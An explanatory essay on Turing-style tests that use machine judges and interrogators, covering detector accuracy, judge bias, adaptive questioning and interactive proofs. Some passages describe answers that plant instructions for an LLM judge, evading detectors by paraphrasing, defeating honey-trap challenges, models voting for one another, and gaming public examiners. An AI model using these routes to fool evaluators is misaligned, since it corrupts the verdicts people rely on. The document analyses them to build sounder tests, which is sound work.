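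Experiments in other media have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT as an untrained judge and found that people did better on captions by nearly 10 percentage points, while ChatGPT did slightly better on word association and consistently better on all three vision tasks. The comparison was uneven because ChatGPT received several captions, words, colours or lists of objects at once, whereas people saw one answer at a time. Comparing answers side by side probably helped ChatGPT, but it can't explain ChatGPT's largest advantage, which was on gaze, because ChatGPT judged those paths one at a time.

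When classifying speakers in conversations, ChatGPT did badly without an example and fairly well with one, correctly identifying 59 per cent of humans and 56 per cent of machines. Its accuracy was close to chance when both speakers were of the same kind, but it beat the trained classifiers when a human was talking to a machine. The example also showed a human talking to a machine. ChatGPT may have inferred that every conversation has one of each, which would make it right about exactly one speaker whenever both were of the same kind. If so, it learned the format of the test from the example, as well as the difference between people and machines.

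Speech seems to be harder. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine AI models listened to spoken dialogues and were right 45 per cent of the time on average, compared with 73 per cent for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 63 per cent. Several models labelled nearly everything as a conversation between humans, while another leaned strongly towards the opposite answer. Such a bias can stay hidden if the model's usual answer is correct for most of the test set.

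### Watt's inverted test and Walsh's Meta-Turing Test

In 1996, Stuart Watt proposed a Turing test with a machine as the judge. He wanted to test *naive psychology*, the ordinary human tendency to recognise minds like our own and attribute thoughts to them. According to *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, a machine passes this *inverted* test if it catches the machines that a human observer would catch, but sees no difference between one person and another and is fooled by any machine good enough to pass the ordinary Turing test.

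By Watt's standard, a judge has to make the same mistakes as people. On overall accuracy, GPTZero is too good at 89 per cent, and so are Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Weaker models such as GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-k2.6 come closest to the original interrogators' 55 per cent on *Inverse Turing Bench*. But overall accuracy is a crude way to apply Watt's definition, because he cared about which machines the judge could catch. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are more accurate than people, but the evaluees that are hard for people are also hard for them.

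Watt thought that a judge more accurate than humans might have a different kind of intelligence, one better at telling minds apart. *Inverse Turing Bench* gives a strong reason to doubt this. GPTZero, which models word patterns, not minds, outperformed every language model tested. If a program can excel at the task without attributing thoughts to anyone, a good score is weak evidence that a judge has naive psychology. This doesn't matter if the goal is only accurate verdicts.

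Toby Walsh's *Meta-Turing Test* has humans and machines judge each other. Messina (2025) writes in *Dual Turing Test* that attention shifts from the candidate to the evaluator, whose criteria and biases are also examined. Each participant then has two scores, one for how often others take it for human and one for how often its own verdicts are right. These scores can differ widely. The best version of GPT-4 was excellent at imitating humans but dreadful at judging, whereas GPTZero is an excellent judge that can't hold a conversation.

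Mutual judging has a weakness if the group decides by majority. In a group like the Turing Hotel's, with 19 language models and 17 people, each model is judged by 18 other models and 17 people. If the models voted for each other, by arrangement or because their verdicts favoured each other's style, they could certify one another as human even if every person disagreed. Organisers can prevent this by scoring each verdict against their own record of who is human, and by reporting human and machine votes separately.

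### Accuracy against an opponent

All the accuracies so far are averages over evaluees that made no attempt to fool that particular judge. Messina's *dual Turing test* asks what a judge can guarantee against an opponent that knows how it works. In each of N rounds, a person and a machine answer the same new question, and the judge has to identify the machine. Both answers must reach a minimum quality, τ, and may differ in quality by no more than δ, so that neither a stupid answer nor a dazzling one gives the machine away. The opponent chooses the machine's answers to make the judge's accuracy as low as possible. The designer then looks for the judge f whose lowest accuracy is highest:

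max over judges f of [min over allowed machine answers of (correct verdicts ÷ N)]

If this value is at least 0.7, the judge will be right in at least 70 per cent of rounds, whatever the opponent does within the rules.

Such a guarantee is very hard to meet. The opponent knows the judge's method, so it will win any round in which the judge would rank some acceptable answer as more human than the person's. The judge can therefore guarantee 70 per cent only if at least 70 per cent of rounds have no such answer. This is conceivable for a short factual question with few possible answers, but a person asked to console a friend will seldom write the most human-looking reply possible. Messina reports no experiments, and it is hard to see how a judge with fixed rules could meet the standard on open questions.

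The framework is still useful for interpreting the results of *Inverse Turing Bench*. GPTZero's failure on ELIZA would hardly count in Messina's game, because ELIZA's replies are too poor to meet any sensible minimum standard. GPTZero scored high against every good imitator in the benchmark, but none of them was designed to fool it. Jones and Bergen chose their persona prompt because it worked on people, and it also worked on judges that read as people do. An opponent who wanted to beat GPTZero would instead change the statistical pattern of the text. Messina notes that earlier detectors of machine-written news did very well on fixed collections of text but failed against simple paraphrasing.

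As a defence, he proposes training language models to be detectable. During training, a detector would score each reply, and the model would lose reward for any reply the detector couldn't identify as a machine's. People and programs would then search for replies the detector still misses, and the developer would retrain the detector and the model in turn. This might work well for companies that want their chatbots to be recognisable, but it won't affect anyone who trains a model to deceive. A model could also learn to add a mark that this detector picks up but other judges don't notice.

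### Judges that favour their own kind

Another danger is that a machine judge marking the quality of answers may favour its own or those of a closely related model. One possible reason is that language models tend to assign higher probability to text from a language model than to text by a person. A detector uses that high probability as evidence that a machine wrote the text. A model asked for a mark out of ten might instead treat it as a sign of fluency and give a higher mark.

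GPT-4 tended to label GPT-4 witnesses human, but this is weak evidence that it favours its own output. Students judging in the displaced test were even more likely to take the best GPT-4 witness for a human, and they can't have been favouring their own output, so the witness was probably just convincing.

To show favouritism, a tester needs at least two judges and two models to be judged. Suppose models A and B each mark both models' answers. If both judges put A's answers one point ahead, A may just have written better answers. If each puts its own answers one point ahead, at least one of them is favouring itself. Independent marks from people, or a checkable right answer, would then show which. Hiding the models' names is easy and sensible, but a judge could still favour answers for their style.

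The usual remedy is a panel of judges, which helps only if their errors are reasonably independent. If three independent judges are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority vote will be right 78 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the panel is no better than one judge. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed on 69 per cent of transcripts, whereas two independent judges as accurate as those models would have agreed on about 55 per cent. Some of the extra agreement comes from ELIZA, which both models always recognised. Even so, two models from one company make a poor panel, and a language model paired with a statistical detector would be better.

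### Answers that address the judge

A language model reads its instructions and the material to be judged as one stretch of text. If an evaluee's answer contains a sentence addressed to the judge, such as a claim that an expert has already approved the answer, the judge may take it into account or even follow it as an instruction. A support vector machine only calculates which side of a boundary a text falls on. It doesn't process claims or instructions as such, though it can still misclassify an unusual text.

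This could happen without anyone planning to corrupt a verdict. Some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators tried to jailbreak the witness. If any of those conversations are in *Inverse Turing Bench*, the machine judges read the same jailbreak instructions. The judges were told to ignore the interrogator's messages and look only at the witness's, but a language model may not follow that instruction.

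A firmer defence is to remove whatever the judge doesn't need. GPTZero was slightly more accurate when it received only the witnesses' words (89 per cent) than when it received the whole dialogue (86 per cent). In an ability test, the evaluee could return only a number or a choice from a list, so that it can't add text to persuade the judge. For long answers, the tester can instead mark the answer clearly as material to be judged, check whether the verdict changes when any sentence about grading is cut, and plant a few wrong answers with persuasive remarks to see whether the judge accepts them. A judge that accepts them is unsafe to use alone, even if it is accurate on honest answers.

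### Rigged votes and selective entries

Public chatbot leaderboards often use a crowd of visitors instead of a fixed judge. Each visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then turns the votes into a ranking. Since models near the top often have nearly equal scores, a small number of dishonest votes can change their order.

Suppose two equally good models have met 1,000 times and each has won 500 honest votes. Adding 50 dishonest votes for one of them raises its share to 550 out of 1,050, or 52.4 per cent. This is a lead of about 17 points on the Elo scale, which rankings of this kind borrow from chess. To vote this way, a cheat has to recognise the favoured model from its anonymous answers. Zhang and colleagues' classifiers detected some systems much more easily than others, which suggests that systems have individual styles, so removing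 the names may not be enough to hide their identities.

A developer could get the same lead without any false votes. If it privately enters ten equally good versions of a model, collects 1,000 votes on each and publishes only the best result, luck will typically bring that result to about 52.4 per cent, and the ranking will be wrong. The remedy is to publish the results of all the versions entered, or to collect new votes on the chosen version and publish only those.

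False votes need different defences. Requiring accounts and limiting votes makes each false vote harder to cast. Sites can mix in comparisons with an obvious right answer and give less weight to voters who fail them, although a careful cheat will answer those correctly. A site can also publish a bound on how far a given number of corrupted votes could move each rank, so readers know which differences to ignore.

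Leaderboards for judges can also be manipulated. *Inverse Turing Bench* lets anyone download its conversation pairs and submit verdicts for scoring. On any leaderboard that works this way, someone can gradually work out the right answers by repeatedly changing a few verdicts and seeing how the score changes. Limits on submissions and a hidden set of pairs would make this harder. The benchmark's makers have instead withheld their detailed analysis of the judges' errors, so that nobody can tune a system to the clues. They also plan to release harder dialogues if developers start training on the present ones.

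### AI among the human participants

Turing-style tests usually need people as witnesses or judges, and researchers now recruit many of them online. Participants who are paid by the task may paste the questions into a chatbot, and some accounts may be run entirely by programs. If this happens among the witnesses, some answers labelled as human come from machines, and a judge who correctly identifies them is marked wrong.

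The effect is largest for good judges. Suppose that one in five of the captions labelled human in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had come from AI. A perfect judge would then appear to be right about only 80 per cent of human captions, and its average over the two kinds of caption would fall from 100 to 90 per cent. The trained classifier's average would fall from about 77 to 72 per cent. The human judges' average would fall only from 57 to 55 per cent, because they could hardly tell the two kinds apart. The error would therefore make the classifier's lead look smaller than it was.

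If human judges use AI, their results can be biased in either direction. A worker who asks a good model for every verdict will make people look better at detection than they are, and one who asks a bad model will make them look worse. The reported difference between human and machine judges would then partly be a difference between machines.

To guard against careless work, Zhang and colleagues hired workers with good records, discarded some very fast responses, asked simple questions about the pictures and conversations, and inserted nonsense answers that any attentive judge should recognise as a machine's. These checks are good at finding people who click at random, but they are nearly useless against a language model, which is never inattentive and can easily name the topic of a conversation.

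Using a detector to screen participants wrongly excludes many people when most participants are honest. If AI wrote 50 of 1,000 captions, a detector as accurate as Zhang and colleagues' caption classifier would flag about 42 of those 50, but also 266 of the 950 that people wrote. Excluding everyone it flags would remove more than a quarter of the real people, probably starting with those whose writing is most like a machine's, and so make humans look easier to recognise than they are. Correcting the totals for the detector's known error rates is safer than excluding individuals.

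The best defence is to watch some of the participants. Zhang and colleagues repeated their tests with judges in the laboratory, where outside help is much easier to prevent. The results were similar to the online ones for captions and word association, and laboratory judges were slightly more accurate on conversation. The main findings are therefore unlikely to be the result of online judges using chatbots. The laboratory tests didn't check the people who supplied the human answers, but the first version of the manuscript dates from November 2022, so many of those answers were probably written before ChatGPT was available. Researchers who collect new human answers online don't have that protection.

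## Machine interrogators that choose the questions

The machine judges in *Inverse Turing Bench* had to work with whatever questions other people had asked. An interrogator can do better by looking for a question that humans and machines answer differently. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains the advantage in terms of probability. Under any given way of choosing questions, humans produce one distribution of transcripts and machines produce another. The *total variation distance* measures how far the two differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If humans and machines are equally common, the best possible judge is right with probability

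½ × (1 + distance)

Suppose 80 per cent of humans and 30 per cent of machines answer yes to some question. The distance is 0.5, so a judge relying on that answer alone can be right at most 75 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of both groups answer yes, a judge can do no better than guess without asking a different question.

Choosing questions matters just as much in an ability test, because a question that every system answers correctly can't show which is better. A *machine adversary* is a program that acts as the interrogator and looks for questions that the evaluee fails.

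### The adversary's loop

A machine adversary works in repeated rounds of six steps. The table shows one round of a very simple adversary that tests whether an evaluee can follow a chain of arithmetic operations.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Draw material | The data resource, here a list of operations | A starting number and four operations |
| Build a question | The material and a sentence template | "Start with 7. Double it, subtract 5, triple the result and add 4." |
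| Obtain the answer key | The question | 31, computed by a program |
| Ask | The question without the key | The evaluee's reply |
| Score | The reply and the key | Right or wrong |
| Choose the next question | All the scores so far | The length of the next chain |

A machine interrogator can't ask about anything missing from its source material. *JudgeAgent* (2025) describes an interviewer that starts from existing benchmark questions. Questions built only from the benchmark's reference texts would be very similar to the originals, so the interviewer draws on a graph of connected topics, starting at the topic closest to one in the original question. This broadens the test, but only to topics in the graph.

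A badly built question may be much easier than its author intended. A chain of 30 operations that includes "multiply by zero" is only as hard as the part after the zero. Open questions can also be too easy. In *You're Hired* (2026), a small language model interviews other models to decide which should join a team. According to its instructions, a generic request to explain a concept will get a good answer from almost any competent model and reveal nothing useful.

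The answer key is usually the hardest part to produce. Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, argues that evaluators often overlook the effort of producing a question and verifying the answer, as distinct from solving it. He calls this the "cognitive-judge problem". A difficult maze takes work to design, but anyone can see whether a robot got out. A translation of a poem is hard to check. Sometimes an adversary can work backwards from the answer. For example, it can multiply the primes 1,009 and 2,003 and ask for the prime factors of 2,021,027, without being able to factorise large numbers itself.

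When no simple calculation gives the answer key, designers can prepare the marking program before the test. *InteractBench* (2026) does this for programming problems in which the solver must uncover hidden information through queries. Language models draft one program that generates test cases and another that responds to the queries. A further model selects a draft, the system runs it, and any failure goes back to the models for another attempt. Experienced competitive programmers then revise and approve the result, so humans still guarantee the key although they no longer mark each answer. Where the rules allow, the designers also submit sample solutions to the official marking system to check whether the two agree.

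An interrogator can give away the answer in its questions, especially if it offers hints. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes written conversational exams for students, run by two language models. A hidden evaluator has the marking criteria and directs what the interviewer asks next. The interviewer converses with the student but has no access to the criteria, so it can reveal less. The designers tested the system on simulated students, including some that tried to extract answers or insert instructions. Even with the two roles separated, they had to ensure that students got no credit for ideas the interviewer had introduced.

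Scoring can fail even when the question makes no sense. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) describes a competition whose organisers scrambled questions or replaced them with random text and had models answer them. The baseline evaluator's average rating fell only from 65 to 49. Some models may have earned good marks by noticing that the question was unanswerable, but the organisers doubt that this explains such a small drop.

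A language model can also stop behaving like an examiner. *TestAgent* (2025), which describes a conversational tester for people, examined 50 failed interactions. The model had invented material in 34 per cent of them, abandoned its role as tester in 28 per cent and wrongly marked something as incorrect in 12 per cent. These are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often the tester fails overall.

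### Finding the level at which an evaluee fails

Suppose an evaluee can handle chains of up to 26 operations and fails on anything longer. The adversary can find this limit by repeatedly halving the range of lengths still in doubt. It tries 32 operations (wrong), 16 (right), 24 (right), 28 (wrong), 26 (right) and 27 (wrong). This takes six questions, whereas a fixed test with one chain of each length from 1 to 63 would take 63.

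Real evaluees don't fail at a sharp cutoff. If this one is right only 90 per cent of the time on chains of 16 operations, it has a one in ten chance of getting the second question wrong. The adversary will then never try a longer chain, and will report a limit of 15 or less. A safer rule is to add one operation after a right answer and remove one after a wrong answer. The chain length then stays near the point where the evaluee is right about half the time.

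That is also where each answer is most informative. If the chance of a right answer is p, the expected information from asking, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 bit when p is 0.5, but only about 0.08 bits when p is 0.99. Hernández-Orallo therefore argues that a machine examiner should look for questions at the edge of the evaluee's ability, or for surprises such as a failure on a question that should have been easy, rather than just for failures, which it could always get by asking impossibly hard questions. Surprises matter more to a tester looking for faults, while one measuring ability needs questions at the edge of it.

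Both depend on a good measure of difficulty. If the evaluee can run a calculator program, it may answer chains of any length correctly, and the number of operations will no longer be a useful measure of difficulty.

### A machine as the reference

*Turing Tests with Turing Machines* (Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, 2012) replaced the humans in Turing's game with Turing machines, idealised computers that can represent any program.

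Their simplest game is *matching pennies*. Two players each choose heads or tails at the same time. The predictor wins a point if the choices match, the evader wins a point if they differ, and the loser loses a point. A program does well if it can spot the pattern in its opponent's play. But a player that chooses truly at random wins half its rounds in the long run against any opponent, so the game can't measure players that use chance.

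The game closest to Turing's has three players. An interrogator produces a series of outputs, a reference program tries to predict them, and the evaluee tries to imitate the reference. If the interrogator has produced 2, 4 and 6 and will produce 8 next, a good reference will say 8, and the evaluee should say 8 too. The interrogator earns rewards for two things, a reference that predicts well and an evaluee that differs from the reference. A weight α between 0 and 1 sets the importance of the first. If a match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0, the rewards are:

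| Outcome | Reference | Evaluee | Interrogator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference right, evaluee agrees with it | 1 | 1 | α |
| Reference right, evaluee differs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reference wrong, evaluee agrees with it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reference wrong, evaluee differs | 0 | 0 | 1 − α |

If α is 1, the interrogator can earn full marks with trivial questions that both players get right. If α is 0, it can produce random strings. The reference can then only guess and the evaluee can't follow it, so the interrogator wins without learning anything. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues don't settle which value of α is best. But with these simple rewards, any value between the extremes rewards the interrogator most for a question that the reference gets right and the evaluee gets wrong, which is what a tester wants. The choice of α matters only when the interrogator can't find such a question.

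The game still compares the evaluee with a reference, though not a human one. The evaluee gets no credit for being right when the reference is wrong, so it can't show that it is better than the reference. Turing's game has the same difficulty, since a machine has to hide its skill at arithmetic to pass as human.

One way round this is to keep improving the reference. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest starting with a large population of programs, testing them against each other, and giving those that do well a greater chance of serving as references in the next round. A program's new weight is proportional to

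r × (old weight) + (1 − r) × (score)

where r controls how slowly the population changes. If two programs start with equal weights of 0.5 and score 0.8 and 0.2, an r of 0.5 gives them new weights of 0.65 and 0.35. After many rounds, the references should be much stronger than the ones at the start. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues concede that the full procedure seems intractable and suggest chess-style ratings as a practical substitute.

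### What a score means without a reference

In 2020, Hernández-Orallo went further and removed the reference, the real thing that an imitator is compared with. He distinguishes *Turing testing*, in which a machine judge still makes that comparison, from *adversarial testing*, in which a tester questions a subject that has nobody to imitate. Gonçalves's proposed test is of the adversarial kind.

Hernández-Orallo argues for replacing human judges because they are easily fooled into seeing understanding where there is none, and because they find it increasingly hard to invent and check questions that challenge the best systems. Training would make them better judges, but he expects them to reach a plateau that machines could pass. His evidence is that programs judge people's personalities from social media data better than other people do. Judging personality is very different from marking difficult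 answers, so this gives his prediction only modest support.

Without a reference, the score needs a meaningful scale. A program has reached the maximum score of 999,990 in the video game Pac-Man, almost four times the best human score that Hernández-Orallo cites, but calling it four times as good would be silly because the points are arbitrary. Medical diagnosis has a firmer standard, since doctors can wait to see whether a patient develops cancer within five years, regardless of what any expert predicted. A scale can also come from how the questions are made, as with a limit of 26 operations, which means the same thing whether or not anyone else takes the test.

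The test therefore measures how far an evaluee can get along a chosen scale of difficulty. It does not show whether 26 operations is impressive or useful. People can take the same test, and Hernández-Orallo would still include them, but as a scattered group of points on the scale, not as its upper limit. He acknowledged in 2020 that there had been little progress on practical tests of this kind over the previous decade.

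### Worst cases and traps

Messina's dual Turing test concerns the accuracy a judge can guarantee against the most evasive machine. In the formal game, the prompts come from a set, and no player chooses them strategically. An interrogator that could search for revealing prompts would give the judge's side an extra move.

Messina organises the prompts into three phases of equal length. The first covers facts and calculation (137 times 46, for instance), the second reasoning and wordplay, and the third asks for personal stories and empathy. If the judge's accuracy falls below a threshold such as 80 per cent in an early phase, the organisers can add practice rounds. If the judge does well throughout, the organisers can introduce prompts that mix the phases.

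He expects the third phase to be the hardest for machines, but Jones and Bergen's results suggest otherwise, since questions about human experience were among the least useful their interrogators asked. The quality rule is also difficult to apply, because someone has to establish that the human's and the machine's answers are about equally good before a round counts. That is fairly easy for a multiplication, but for a message of condolence it requires a score for emotional depth, so the rule moves part of the judging problem into the quality score.

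In *A Honey Turing Test*, Yan has the interrogator set traps for machines. A challenge can combine a "honey" part that only machines should perceive with a plain part that only humans should perceive, or the interrogator can mix separate trap questions with ordinary ones. A machine that falls for the trap gives a predictable answer that a human would almost never give. For example, tiny changes to a picture of a cat can make an image classifier label it guacamole. People still see a cat, so a respondent who answers "guacamole" is very probably a machine.

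The machine must not be able to recognise the trap, or it will avoid it. The trap must also not produce machine answers that look like human mistakes, or the test could classify people as machines. In one existing design, altered images of text made programs misread single letters. Those mistakes look like typing errors, and Yan warns that a judge could find it very difficult to tell a bot from a dyslexic user. The risk is worse when a website questions visitors one at a time than in Messina's test, where the judge knows that each pair contains exactly one machine. The website could exclude a real person without its operators noticing.

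Yan also describes how a machine can defeat such traps by solving each challenge twice, once with deep learning, which the altered images are designed to mislead, and once with a method that is much less sensitive to small changes. If the answers agree, the challenge is probably safe. If they differ, the machine gives the second method's answer. He concludes that no existing design based on altered images withstands this attack. The honey test is a useful specification, but nobody has yet built a trap that meets it.

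Trap questions in plain text are easier to write but may not last. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of asking GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, who was president of the United States in 1600. The model answered Queen Elizabeth I. Once such a question is well known, a developer can easily train the next model to avoid the mistake.

### Models that interview other models

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, built one of the more fully tested versions of the loop. GPT-4o altered benchmark questions, put them to six models and marked the replies. When a model answered wrongly, GPT-4o pointed towards the mistake without giving the answer and let the model try again. GPT-4o also asked follow-up questions. The table shows the share of 500 mathematics problems each model got right.

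| Evaluee | Original question | Altered question | After one round of feedback | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45% | 30% | 43% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40% | 25% | 44% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 13% | 22% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 8% | 24% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 14% | 9% | 22% | 35% |

All the models did worse on the altered questions. Part of the drop comes from stricter marking, because the interviewer checked the working as well as the answer. GPT-3.5 reached the right answer through faulty steps in 3 per cent of the problems.

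Feedback changed the models' ranking. Qwen was ahead of Llama-3.1-70B on the first attempt but well behind after two rounds, so the interview also measured how well a model uses criticism. That ability is useful in an assistant but differs from solving a problem unaided. Feedback also reveals some information, since a model that learns its answer was wrong can rule that answer out.

The interviewer clearly adapted its follow-up questions to the evaluee's answers. In MT-Bench, a fixed set of 80 two-question tasks, 27 of the second questions depend on the first answer. The interviewer asked 54 such questions when the evaluee was GPT-4o and 44 when it was Qwen, the weakest model on these tasks. A fixed follow-up may make no sense after an unexpected answer. One task asked for four headlines and then for changes to the second, but DeepSeek had replied to the first request with computer code.

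Kim and colleagues chose GPT-4o because it was the most accurate interviewer they tried, at about 90 per cent. If it misjudged right and wrong answers equally often, a perfect evaluee would score 90 per cent and one that got everything wrong would score 10 per cent. GPT-4o was also one of the evaluees, so it may show the favouritism that affects other machine judges.

*LivingArena* (2026) avoids that conflict by using a panel of three judge models that don't compete. Its ten competing models form 45 pairs. Each pair plays eight matches of ten rounds, with each model asking the questions in four of the matches, for a total of 3,600 rounds. *LivingArena* also checks whether a weakness recurs on related questions, which would suggest a real gap rather than an accidental wrong answer.

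Machine interrogators that are free to ask anything don't necessarily ask about ability, and they seem to find style a convenient clue, as people do. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, one AI agent questions another to find out whether it is a particular model. When the researchers told the questioners to ignore style and claims about identity and to test what the other agent could do, performance fell, most of all when Claude Opus 4.6 was the questioner. Adding an instruction to ask hard questions recovered only part of the lost performance, and only for some pairs of models.

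### Whether a weak adversary can ask hard questions

An adversary no better than the evaluee may be unable to think of a hard question or recognise a right answer. Tournaments in which models set problems for each other partly support this worry. In *MathDuels* (2026), 19 models wrote and solved mathematics problems, and 39 per cent of the problems were solved by every model. The three best earlier solvers failed on problems by the two strongest newcomers at 3.4 times the rate they failed on problems by the other participants.

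Solving ability is only part of the explanation. The best solver in that tournament was not the best model overall, because the overall rating also counted the difficulty of the problems each model wrote. *League of LLMs* (2025) found a similar split among eight models on programming tasks. OpenAI's o3-mini was good at solving the others' questions but wrote some of the easiest ones. A tester should therefore choose an adversary for its record of writing useful questions rather than assume that the best solver will do.

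The adversary also needs less ability when a program can check the answer. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025) uses verifiable challenges so that weaker language models can distinguish between stronger ones. Hernández-Orallo argues that a tester need not be more capable than the system it tests, since it can generate problems at random from a suitable family. The arithmetic adversary is an extreme case, because it can find the limit of a sophisticated model without understanding anything.

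This answers the objection for mathematics, programming and other subjects where answers are easy to check. It doesn't help much with literary translation or legal advice, where the adversary has to judge quality as well as ask the question. Testers who use only checkable questions may measure only the abilities that are easy to check.

### Learning the examiner instead of the subject

An evaluee that trains against one adversary may learn patterns specific to that adversary. In a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), for example, one network, the generator, produces images, and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Each improves by exploiting the other's mistakes. The generator is trained to fool that particular discriminator, which is not quite the same as producing a realistic picture.

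Hernández-Orallo shows three pictures of a cockerel from BigGAN, a large generative adversarial network. Two are fairly realistic, but the third looks like conjoined twins. The generator had trained against a capable discriminator and still made a mistake that any child would notice. The pictures show why success against one judge is weak evidence of success against another, though they don't prove that the generator had learned its discriminator's particular blind spots, since it may simply have been imperfect.

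Something similar could easily happen in an ability test. If the interrogator is public, a developer can run it millions of times and reward the model for high scores. The model may learn the template behind the arithmetic chains or the phrases that earn high marks. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt is a mild example, because they had fitted it to human judges and it hardly affected GPTZero.

Hernández-Orallo responds by letting the interrogator keep learning too, so that it can drop questions that are no longer informative. He also makes feedback to the imitator optional in Turing testing, and withholding it gives the imitator less to learn from. These are sensible defences, but changing the interrogator between evaluations also changes the test, so a higher score the next year could be due to a better evaluee or an easier examiner.

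Neither Hernández-Orallo nor Messina, who proposes repeated training against an updated detector, reports an experiment that measures this kind of overfitting. A tester could measure it with two adversaries that use different data resources and question styles. The developer would train the evaluee against one and never see the other. If the score rose 20 points with the familiar adversary and 5 with the hidden one, most of the improvement would probably be specific to the familiar adversary. Testers would need to keep the second adversary secret and eventually replace it, because developers could learn some information about it from each published score.

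### Comparing systems that answered different questions

Adaptive questioning also makes scores harder to compare. If an adversary adjusts its questions until each evaluee gets half of them right, every evaluee will score about 50 per cent. Evaluees can also be tested on different topics. The interviewer in *You're Hired* picks a new topic from a list of five for each of its four questions, so every interview leaves one topic out. One candidate may get no question about programming, and another no question about honesty.

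The usual solution is to estimate the difficulty of the questions along with the ability of the evaluees. *MathDuels* uses the *Rasch model*, a standard method from educational testing, in which

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Suppose evaluee A gets half of its questions right at difficulty 3, and evaluee B gets half right at difficulty 1. Their raw scores are the same, but the model places A two units higher and predicts that A would get about 88 per cent of B's questions right. This comparison works only if the two sets of questions are linked, for example by other evaluees that answered both. Questions that everyone gets right, like 39 per cent of those in *MathDuels*, give almost no information about how the evaluees differ.

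The Rasch model also assumes that a single number can describe each evaluee's ability. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give a counterexample with three programs that play matching pennies. When predicting, Constant always plays heads. Copier and Contrary both open with tails, and from then on Copier repeats its opponent's opening move while Contrary repeats the opposite of that move. When evading, each program plays the reverse of the move its rule gives. After the opening round, Copier always beats Constant and Constant always beats Contrary. If one number described ability, Copier should therefore beat Contrary comfortably, but they draw.

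They conclude that an average over many opponents is a more meaningful score, but the average depends on which opponents take part. If a tournament included many programs like Constant, Copier's average would rise and Contrary's would fall, although neither program had changed. The same could happen when language models question each other, if some are especially good at exposing one rival's weakness.

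A more direct solution is to give every evaluee the same core questions and adapt only afterwards. Kim and colleagues put the same altered questions to every model in their main comparison. They used follow-ups mainly to find out why a model had failed or what it had left out, not to compare accuracy.

Even with the same opening questions, an interview can be less repeatable than a fixed test. Kim and colleagues repeated their interviews five times in each setting. For factual questions, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 2.4 percentage points on the first answer to 0.8 on the fifth. In mathematics it rose from 3.6 to 7.0 points, mainly because feedback on hard problems sometimes led to a right answer and sometimes didn't. A five-point lead in mathematics after several rounds of feedback could therefore easily disappear if the tester repeated the interview.

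## What a weaker examiner can prove about a stronger machine

A simple program can test a much cleverer system on arithmetic because it can compute the answers itself. It can't compute the answers to harder questions, but computer scientists have found ways for a weak party to check a strong one. In an *interactive proof*, a *prover* claims that something is true, and a *verifier* with far less computing power checks the claim by asking random questions. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and Gonçalves relies on it for his machine examiner.

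### A guessing game with two graphs

*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) explains the idea with a protocol about graphs. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. For example, four points joined in a row are not isomorphic to one point joined to three others. Both graphs have four points and three lines, but only the second has a point where three lines meet. With thousands of points, it can be very hard to tell whether two graphs are isomorphic, and no known method is guaranteed to be fast for every pair.

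Suppose the prover claims that two large graphs, G0 and G1, are not isomorphic. Each round has four moves:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose G0 or G1.
2. It shuffles the labels of the chosen graph and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which of the two graphs the shuffled one came from.
4. If the prover is wrong, the verifier rejects the claim. If the prover is right, the verifier plays another round or accepts.

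If the claim is true, the shuffled graph matches only one of the originals, so a prover that can compare graphs is right every time. If the claim is false, the shuffled graph matches both, so the prover can only guess and passes k rounds with probability 1 in 2^k. That is 1 in 1,024 for ten rounds and about 1 in a million for twenty.

The verifier knows the right reply without solving the hard problem because it started from the answer, just as an adversary can multiply two primes and then ask for the factors. Extra computing power doesn't help a bluffing prover, since the shuffled graph contains no information about the coin toss. Both properties are useful to a tester when the evaluee is more capable.

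The guarantee holds only if the prover can't see the coin or predict the verifier's random-number generator. Otherwise, it could give the right reply every time without comparing any graphs. Other interactive proofs let the prover see each random choice after the verifier has made it. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, calls these *public-coin* proofs. Even in these, the prover must not know the choices in advance. An examiner that asks its questions in a predictable order loses this protection.

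A bluffer has a 1 in 2^k chance of passing k rounds, but this is not the chance that a prover who has passed is a bluffer. Suppose the verifier plays five rounds with each of 1,000 provers making such a claim, and only one is telling the truth. About 31 of the 999 bluffers will pass along with the honest prover, so only about 3 per cent of passes will be genuine. With twenty rounds, the expected number of bluffers who pass falls to about 0.001.

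The protocol also proves only a narrow claim, that these two graphs differ. The prover may have passed by using a shortcut that works only on this pair, so the verifier would need to test it on many different pairs to learn whether it can compare graphs in general.

### Bradford and Wollowski's reversed roles

Bradford and Wollowski applied interactive proofs to the Turing test in *A Formalization of the Turing Test* (1994). Gonçalves cites the version they published as an article in 1995.

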